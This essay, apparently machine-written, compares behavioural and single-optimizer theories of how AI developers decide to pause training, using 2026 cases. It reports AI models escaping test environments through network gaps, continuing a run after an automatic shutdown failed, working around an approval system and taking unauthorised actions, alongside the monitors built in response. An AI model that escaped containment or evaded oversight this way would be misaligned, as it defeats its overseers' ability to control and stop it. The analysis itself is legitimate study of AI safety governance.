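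### Anthropic's summer pause

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed around the start of September that it had also paused training. The pause covered unreleased models and lasted several weeks. It followed two incidents that became public in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

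Anthropic had sounded more confident two weeks earlier. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company maintained its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. If Anthropic's own pause lasted several weeks and was over by early September, it had probably begun by August 19. Anthropic may have been talking only about its released models, may have changed its mind later, or may have said it didn't need a pause while already in one. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing when the pause began.

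The date of Anthropic's pause also matters for deciding whether it copied OpenAI. If Anthropic paused in late July, it was reacting to its own incidents. If it paused after August 18, it may have been responding to OpenAI's announcement, as a firm with a social aspiration would. Some people in the industry instead credited an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of four leading developers asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development. For OpenAI, at least, the accident is enough to explain the pause, which began within days of the accident's discovery.

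The changes Anthropic described were closely related to the fault. It built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that such pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

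### The shutdown that failed

On September 20, an OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. The model was supposed to work offline, but it found a gap in the network controls and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that this time OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

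If the 30-minute limit that OpenAI set in August applied to this alert, staff should have stopped the run within about 45 minutes of the escape. They took nearly three hours, which is about two hours too long but far better than the three weeks between the on-call staff's decision in June and the shutdown in July. Staff may also have been slower to act because they expected the automatic system to do it. This is a guess, but it matters for any developer that automates a duty staff used to perform.

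OpenAI disclosed the escape on September 25 and said that it had again paused training of its most advanced models. It also halted testing and any use of those models with tools. Before restarting, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then have people attack the system to look for others. It set no date for restarting. Two months later, a commenter on the forum LessWrong said OpenAI's slowdown that autumn had lasted around six weeks, but cited no source.

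OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned to start a fresh run with better alignment training. TechSpot describes the model as an internal research model, so OpenAI gave up the work it had already put into the run rather than a product it had announced.

That decision goes against what Staw's experiment would suggest, because people usually find it hard to abandon a project they have invested in. The decision would be more impressive if the run was nearly finished, but OpenAI has not said how far along it was. Abandoning a research model also gives up less future revenue than abandoning one about to launch.

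Together, the two pauses fit problemistic search. After the July attack, OpenAI strengthened the network controls that had failed, but in September a model escaped through a nearby gap. The company then stopped much more than the run involved, as the theory predicts when a fix close to the original problem fails. An optimizer would do much the same, because a second escape is evidence that the controls as a whole are less reliable than it had thought.

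### Anthropic's stops in November

On November 30, Amodei described several separate pauses and restrictions, which some reports treated as one. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

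CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on the release hold and reports that the release will be delayed by six weeks. However, the original paragraph, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), applies the six weeks only to pretraining. Amodei gave no end date for the release hold.

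In the same paragraph, he said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. That statement also refers only to pretraining. Amodei did give a trigger for the release hold, saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

His denial leaves out another possible trigger. Even without an incident, a developer can stop because it has learned that its models are more capable than it thought. That month, a securities filing revealed that Anthropic had met its own threshold for automated AI research. Amodei didn't connect the threshold to the postponement, and meeting it doesn't by itself require a delay, but the timing makes it less certain that the postponement had no trigger.

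The pretraining delay is the strongest evidence for the single-optimizer model. Anthropic raised its standard for alignment and security before anything had visibly failed, at the stage where stopping disrupts the least. The behavioral theory can partly explain this through time pacing, because the start of a new model is a natural moment to reconsider. It has more trouble explaining why Anthropic raised its standard while trying to keep up with OpenAI.

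The benefit may have been small, though. If Lifland is right that the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, most of its value must come from the security and alignment work Anthropic does in the meantime. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if that work had not made enough progress by January.

The release hold supports both accounts. When a filter fell short of a standard, Anthropic held back its models while it looked for a fix, as a satisficer would. But it had raised that standard because the models were more capable, which is what an optimizer would do.

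OpenAI has also said that it paused internal use of a new model after incidents in which the model worked around an approval system, and that it then rebuilt its safeguards. Limits on internal use get less attention than delayed launches because customers don't notice them.

### Developers with no known pause

CyberScoop counts Google and Meta among the companies whose models got out of internal tests that summer and, in some cases, broke into real systems. But ABC News reported that, of the attacks companies had disclosed by mid-August, only OpenAI's involved a model that escaped from a closed test. In the others, somebody had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake. In those other cases, a company could more easily conclude that it needed to fix a setting rather than stop training.

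When Anthropic disclosed its pause, Nolan described it as only the second leading developer to do so, after OpenAI. Google and Meta employees had signed the open letter about slowing development, but only OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have paused training. xAI and the Chinese developers hardly appear in the coverage of these pauses. Constantin noted in August that models whose weights anyone can download had also broken out of test environments. Even if the developer of such a model pauses its next training run, it can't stop other people from using the copies they already have.

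The lack of news about pauses at these companies is weak evidence that there were none. OpenAI's first training pause was over before the public heard of it, and Anthropic's may have been too. The public learned of both because the companies chose to write about them. A developer that paused for two weeks in August and had no delayed launch to explain could easily have kept the pause secret.

### Scoring the cases

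Both models predict that developers will stop after accidents and alarming tests, so the scores below depend on details that one model explains more easily than the other.

| Stop | What favors the behavioral theory | What favors the single optimizer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, from April to June | Anthropic restricted access and released a similar model once it had a safeguard. | Defenders could use the delay to fix flaws. | Even |
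| OpenAI's training pause from July | Earlier warnings led to no such pause, but a visible accident did. | The riskiest run waited longest. | Behavioral |
| Astra, August and September | A threshold set off the delay, and sufficient safeguards ended it. | OpenAI acted before it was sure, and kept the high rating before launch. | Behavioral, narrowly |
| Anthropic's summer pause | It followed incidents, and the known fixes were close to the fault. | Too few details are public. | Behavioral, weakly |
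| OpenAI's pause in September | The July repairs had covered the visible fault and missed a similar one. | OpenAI stopped far more than one run and gave up the work it had put into it. | Even |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | It came at a natural break between models. | It came early, without a known failure, and with a higher standard. | Optimizer |
| Anthropic's release hold | Filters missed a standard. | The standard rose with the models' abilities. | Even |

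The behavioral theory better explains what triggers a stop. Its advantage shrinks if the rival theory assumes an optimizer with poor information, because such a developer would also rely on tests and accidents. OpenAI's July pause is then the strongest case for the behavioral theory, because the company's staff already had the information an optimizer would have used. The score for Astra was close, and it could favor the other theory if OpenAI's refusal to lower the rating were given a different weight.

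The record slightly favors satisficing as an explanation of how long stops last. OpenAI tied its restarts to requirements such as closing a gap or passing new tests, and Anthropic did the same with its filters. Neither described weighing one more week of delay against what that week would achieve. The six-week postponement comes closest to a stop of planned length, but it also ends only if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress. Companies might make such calculations in private and publish only the resulting requirement.

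OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped while others were apparently carrying on, which counts strongly against the behavioral theory's prediction that a developer's standard drifts toward those of its rivals. Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". The two companies may have been watching mainly each other, so a stop by one could have raised the other's standard. The order of events fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that both had accidents in the same month.

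Nor do the cases say much about slack, since Anthropic and the loss-making OpenAI both stopped for weeks.

### The warnings that led to nothing

Seven stops are too few to support firm conclusions, and they are not independent. They come from two companies that hire from the same pool of people and follow each other's announcements. OpenAI's July pause overlapped with the Astra delay, and the September escape tested repairs made after the July attack.

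A more serious problem is that stops become public much more often than decisions to carry on. Suppose developers stopped after 7 serious warnings in 2026. They would look very cautious if they had noticed 10 such warnings and reckless if they had noticed 100, but the public record of stops would be the same in both cases.

OpenAI's disclosures give a partial view of the missing cases. By late September, the company had acknowledged dozens more incidents in which its agents took unauthorized actions, according to Kahn, but had announced only two broad training pauses. Dividing one number by the other would be misleading, because many of the incidents were discovered only after the fact and couldn't have prompted anyone to stop a run at the time. To find out how often a developer continues despite warnings, researchers would need a list of the warnings its staff knew about at the time and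 a record of who decided what.

The companies also report their own motives. Both were reportedly preparing to go public when they announced their summer pauses, and Nolan thought they were competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. By November, Anthropic was under pressure from former allies. Nolan reports that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer, and that more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic is sometimes forced to act for reasons that are not obvious from outside. A pause made to answer critics can still reduce risk, but it is poor evidence of what a company would do without outside scrutiny.

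### Could a safety pause hide a poor training run?

If a new model is late because it isn't good enough, its developer can say it is making the model safer. That sounds better, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is true. A company could also present an ordinary gap in its schedule as a safety pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic's delay was "safety-washing" of this kind. In the commenter's scenario, the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later training anyway.

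Other readers replied that faking a pause would be a foolish risk, because hundreds of employees would know, one of them would probably tell the press, and Anthropic would lose a great deal of trust for a small gain. This is a fair argument against an outright lie, but it is weaker when safety is a real reason for a delay that is also convenient, because no employee would have a clear falsehood to report.

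The suspicion doesn't explain the Astra delay well, because the model that came out was far more capable than its predecessor. It also doesn't fit OpenAI's September pause well, since a company looking for a flattering excuse would be unlikely to cite an escaped model and a broken shutdown system. Anthropic delayed pretraining before the run began, so it can't have been hiding a bad run, but it could have been hiding late machines or unfinished research. The release hold is the most open to doubt, because the models are finished and nobody outside knows how good they are.

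Some of this will become easier to check. A poor training run is an unlikely explanation for the hold if the models that Anthropic held back turn out to be excellent, and so is safety if the company releases them with much the same filters as before. The evaluators now inside Anthropic, from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, could also find out whether the machines reserved for November's training run were ready to use, and what staff did with them during the wait.

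## When does the model of a single decision-maker predict better?

The stops of 2026 slightly favored the behavioral theory, but Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run before anything had visibly failed looked more like the choice of a single optimizer. If the optimizer model predicted equally well, it would be the better tool because it is much easier to use. An outsider needs only a rough idea of what a developer wants and what it would lose by delaying, and doesn't have to know who was on call or who read which report.

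### Competition and its survivors

Competition might make firms look like optimizers even if their managers are not. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, began by arguing that managers cannot maximize profit when the future is uncertain. Each option leads to a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap. If one option has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of loss, the goal of maximizing profit doesn't determine which the manager should take.

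Economists can still predict which firms will survive. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one of the roads has gas stations. Someone who knows which road that is can predict that soon only the travelers on it will still be driving, although none of them planned the route.

Milton Friedman went further in 1953. He argued that firms whose habits happen to maximize profit will prosper and expand, so economists may treat firms as if they maximized it. Other firms, he wrote, can be "kept in existence only by the addition of resources from outside" (quoted in *Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of evolutionary theories of strategy). The overview notes that Alchian made the milder claim that selection makes survivors better than their actual competitors but not necessarily optimal. In the same way, the fastest runner wins a race even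 if everyone is loafing. Manne and Zywicki (2014) still defend the milder argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*.

Friedman's exception for firms with outside money applies to much of the AI industry. OpenAI, for example, has kept operating despite large losses because investors funded it.

The economist Sidney Winter tested Friedman's claim in his 1964 dissertation, using simple models of an evolving industry. Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* that the result depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994) noted in *Optimisation and Evolution* that this critique was still less well known than Friedman's essay.

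Among other conditions, firms must keep making decisions in the same way long enough for competition to reward or punish that approach, and the successful firms must expand. Anthropic changed its safety policy so often in 2026 that competition had little time to reward or punish any one version.

Winter and Richard Nelson developed an alternative in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Collins writes in *Nelson and Winter's An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* that firms in this theory follow routines, which play the role of genes. Firms search for improvements or copy them, and the successful firms grow at the expense of the rest. Nelson and Winter's *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (2002) describes the routines as products of both learning and selection. Competition matters as much in this theory as it did for Friedman, but it can only favor routines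 that some firm already has.

Market selection is especially unreliable at removing firms that risk rare disasters. Suppose a careless developer has a 2 percent chance each year of an accident that ruins it, while a careful one has no such risk but grows more slowly. The careless developer has a 90 percent chance of surviving five years, and five such developers have a 60 percent chance of all surviving. During those years, customers and investors would have rewarded the careless developers for their faster growth. An accident that harmed the whole world would also ruin the careful firms, so it couldn't leave them ahead.

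Long survival can also result from luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and an observer who met only the players still ahead might credit them with skill. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Le Mens and Liu, 2017) models performance as skill plus luck and shows that the average skill of survivors can rise at first and later fall if luck in one period is related to luck in the next.

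The argument from competition is therefore most convincing for decisions that a developer makes often and that soon affect its sales, such as pricing, and weak for the decision to stop a dangerous model. Alchian's description of managers even supports the behavioral theory. When managers can't tell what will work, they copy what seems to have worked for others, and the copied practices become rules. Managers follow these rules partly because they would have no excuse if they broke with convention and failed.

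### Founders who can overrule a routine

A company could also act like one decision-maker because one person runs it. Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, replied to Allison by making this case about American presidents. A president appoints the heads of departments, decides whose advice to hear, and can make departments develop new options on any subject he cares about. Departments set policy by themselves only where he isn't paying attention. Krasner added that procedures that change a little at a time can't explain sudden reversals, such as Richard Nixon's visit to China.

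Krasner thought the most important decision in the Cuban missile crisis was President Kennedy's refusal to do nothing or merely protest, and the Air Force's plans played no part in it. A better plan for a surgical strike might not have changed the other decisions either. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and adviser, disliked how much a strike would resemble Pearl Harbor, and a blockade still allowed for a strike later. The failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs had also taught the president to distrust military estimates.

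Several AI developers have leaders with this kind of power. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls xAI. Demis Hassabis co-founded and runs Google DeepMind but answers to its parent company, Alphabet, where Google's founders have long held most of the votes.

Anthropic's founders also hold a narrow majority of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust may be a weak check on them. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the trustees choose one another for one-year terms. Anthropic's lawyers say the company and large, long-standing groups of stockholders can sue to enforce the trust, but neither has much reason to sue trustees for allowing a risky plan that makes money.

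Sam Altman had no comparable block of votes when he returned to OpenAI in 2023, so his power depended on employees who could leave and on Microsoft, which could withdraw its support. Together they formed a coalition in Cyert and March's sense, even though most of its members were united behind him.

Leaders have used their power to change course quickly, as Altman did with his "code red" and Amodei did when he moved staff to safety work. An analyst who expected each month to look much like the last would not have predicted either decision.

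However, Krasner conceded that a leader short of time may have to accept whatever options the organization has ready. He also found Allison more convincing on how governments carry out decisions than on how they make them. Kennedy ordered the Navy to pull the blockade in from 800 miles to 500, but Allison's evidence suggests the ships stayed where they were. The Navy was also forcing Soviet submarines to surface before the president knew it had made contact with them.

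Krasner thought what a president pays attention to reflects his values. But leaders can't attend to a warning that doesn't reach them, as happened with the agents' message board at OpenAI. This doesn't excuse them, because they are also responsible for how warnings reach them. Krasner worried that blaming the bureaucracy gives officials a convenient excuse.

Founder control is evidence that a company has a single decision-maker, but not that this person optimizes. A founder with complete control may still take the first acceptable option, watch only one rival, or refuse to abandon a favorite project.

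### Simple rules and complicated behavior

Allison's rational actor is one person who reasons perfectly and knows everything, while his organization consists of many people with limited abilities, uncertain information and, at times, conflicting goals. Because these models differ in several ways at once, it is hard to tell why one does better. Bendor and Hammond separated four questions: whether there is one decision-maker or many, whether the many share goals, how well they reason, and how much they know. The answers combine into twelve kinds of model.

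If the organizational model fits a case better, any of these differences could be the reason. Comparing it with an optimizer that has poor information removes one of them. Comparing it with a single founder who has ordinary human limits would also be useful.

Bendor and Hammond also thought that Allison had made the rational actor model too easy to reject. In a better version, the actor would have several goals, care about the future as well as the present, and consider how opponents will react. Two such actors can be hard to predict even if both reason perfectly. If the United States inspects Cuba closely, the Soviet Union should not install missiles, and if there are no missiles, close inspection wastes effort. But once the inspections become casual, the Soviet Union gains by installing missiles. No fixed policy works for either side, so each should be unpredictable. A developer and an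 outside evaluator who makes surprise visits could face a similar situation.

Their criticism of the organizational model concerns Allison's step from simple rules to simple, steady behavior. Bendor and Hammond gave a counterexample in which each decision depends only on the one before:

xₜ₊₁ = 3.7 × xₜ × (1 − xₜ)

Starting from 0.4, the rule produces 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913. The numbers look random, although chance plays no part. The example is meant to show only that a fixed rule doesn't guarantee steady behavior, not that any real agency uses this rule.

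Another of their examples is closer to what a developer does. A manager has two methods, which succeed with probabilities p and q, and becomes more likely to repeat a method after a success and less likely after a failure. An optimizer would eventually use only the better method. The manager never settles on one, and in the long run uses the method with probability p this share of the time:

(1 − q) / [(1 − p) + (1 − q)]

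If p is 80 percent and q is 60 percent, the manager uses the better method two-thirds of the time. A developer that learned this way would keep returning to an inferior kind of safety patch.

Organizations can also reason better than their members by dividing a problem among specialists or giving the same problem to several teams. The US Navy had teams work separately on a key component of its Polaris missile so that at least one would finish in time. If each of n independent teams succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If three independent safety reviewers each have a 50 percent chance of noticing a flaw, at least one will notice it 87.5 percent of the time, but someone still has to act on what a single reviewer noticed.

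Bendor and Hammond suggest that Allison judged procedures harshly because he compared them with a perfectly rational person. Simon had started from people with limited abilities, so he saw procedures as a help. Without procedures, Kennedy's government would have had to invent its surveillance flights and its blockade on the spot.

Good routines could lead a developer to the decision an optimizer would make, although nobody there is optimizing. The model of a single decision-maker would then predict a well-run developer's decisions better than a badly run one's. This is compatible with the behavioral theory, but only if we drop the idea that routines make a company easy to predict.

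### Explaining any outcome afterwards

A theory with many targets and rules risks being able to explain any decision. Bendor and Hammond give the example of a judge, whose decision follows from legal rules, but someone who knows all the rules may still be unable to say which precedent the judge will choose. The useful test of such a theory is whether anyone could have named the rule before the decision.

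Aspiration levels raise the same problem. An analyst could measure a developer's performance by its benchmark scores, revenue or number of users, and compare each with the developer's own past, its average rival or its best rival. That makes nine comparisons, and most developers will be ahead on some and behind on others. The analyst could attribute OpenAI's "code red" to Google's better model, but if OpenAI had stayed calm, could have attributed that to ChatGPT's popularity.

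In 2014, Philip Bromiley and Jared Harris compared common ways of measuring aspirations and found that the results depend on which one researchers use. Even after settling on a measure, an analyst can choose which response to poor performance to predict, because studies have linked it to more risk-taking, to more caution and to rigidity.

The optimizer model has a similar weakness. As Krasner describes it, the analyst already knows what a government did and looks for values that would make that action the best choice. An analyst can likewise explain any release by supposing that the developer valued its lead, and any pause by supposing that it feared an accident.

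Researchers could avoid this by writing down their predictions before a developer decides. To test the behavioral theory, they would have to name the measure of performance, the rivals, the weight given to past results, which goal the developer would address first if it missed two, and how soon it would respond. To test the optimizer model, they would have to name whose losses count, how much a delay would reduce the risk, and what the developer would give up by delaying.

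For example, researchers might predict that if a developer's best model trails the average of two named rivals on a named benchmark for two months, its next model will get at least a quarter less testing time than the last one. Evidence could clearly contradict that prediction. Researchers should also include cases where a developer didn't pause, and compare both decision models with the simple forecast that the developer will repeat its last decision, because a decision model is only useful if it predicts better than that.

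### Choosing and automating routines

Somebody chose each routine, perhaps after careful thought. If OpenAI's leaders had weighed the harm from false alarms against the danger of delay before setting their 30-minute limit for severe alerts, staff who followed it would be carrying out an optimizer's plan. Krasner similarly called procedures rational, given how much effort it takes to look for options and coordinate people. The two models' predictions would then differ only once conditions changed and the limit needed revising.

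A company that reaches a threshold for the first time has no routine for it, so its leaders should have more freedom. Even so, when OpenAI first rated a model, Astra, Critical, it already had a written framework and a restricted-access program to draw on. Krasner acknowledged that organizations tend to offer plans they already have for similar situations. This suggests that leaders should matter most the first time, and that OpenAI will probably handle its next Critical model much as it handled Astra.

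AI is taking over some of this work, and its overall effect is uncertain. Software applies a rule the same way at any hour, so automated monitoring makes a company's behavior more routine. But it can also fail, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did in September.

Leaders can change an AI monitor's instructions in an afternoon, while retraining hundreds of people may take months. An AI system that read every incident report could also connect warnings from different teams and report them directly to the chief executive. Anthropic has already met its threshold for automated AI research. If a founder needs fewer people to do the work, fewer can object or slow it down.

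The founder would then depend on what the AI systems reported, and both METR's investigation and OpenAI's tests of Astra gave reasons not to trust such systems fully. Copies of one model are also likely to miss the same things, so three copies offer less protection than three independent reviewers. There is still little public evidence on how automation affects decisions to stop.

### Combining the two models

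Winter wrote that a good theory of the firm would show when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption. The table applies the same idea to stops. Its entries are inferences from the arguments and cases above.

| | The single optimizer should predict better | The behavioral theory should predict better |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A leader who is already paying attention | Staff on duty, or a committee with a set procedure |
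| Time available | Weeks or months | Hours, or until a fixed date |
| Results of past decisions | Frequent and quick to appear | Rare, delayed or hard to interpret |
| Similar cases in the past | None | Several |
| What a stop requires | A change of plan | Action by several teams |

Many decisions have features from both columns, so a combined model may do better than either. In such a model, leaders choose only at rare moments. Routines determine whether a warning reaches them, what they learn about it and which options they have. If the warning doesn't reach them, staff follow the usual procedure. The probability of a stop is:

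r × s + (1 − r) × d

Here r is the probability that the warning reaches a leader, s is the probability that the leader then orders a stop, and d is the probability that staff stop the work without the leader.

Suppose a quarter of serious warnings reach the chief executive, who orders a stop in 80 percent of those cases, and staff never stop work on their own. The developer then stops after 20 percent of serious warnings. If the chief executive always ordered a stop, this would rise only to 25 percent. If three-quarters of the warnings reached the chief executive, who still ordered a stop in 80 percent of cases, it would rise to 60 percent. If instead only a quarter reached the chief executive but staff stopped work after half of the rest, it would rise to 57.5 percent.

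A combined model can also let an analyst be vague. Bendor and Hammond criticized Allison for later merging two of his models before their assumptions were clear, which can easily lead to contradictory claims. An analyst who decides afterwards whether a choice came from the leader or from a routine can explain any outcome, so they have to say in advance which decisions they attribute to the leader.

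A change of chief executive would be a good test. If the new chief executive has different values, decisions about starting training runs should change quickly, but the way staff handle overnight alerts should stay the same until somebody rewrites the procedure. If both changed at once, the model of a single decision-maker would be enough to explain them.
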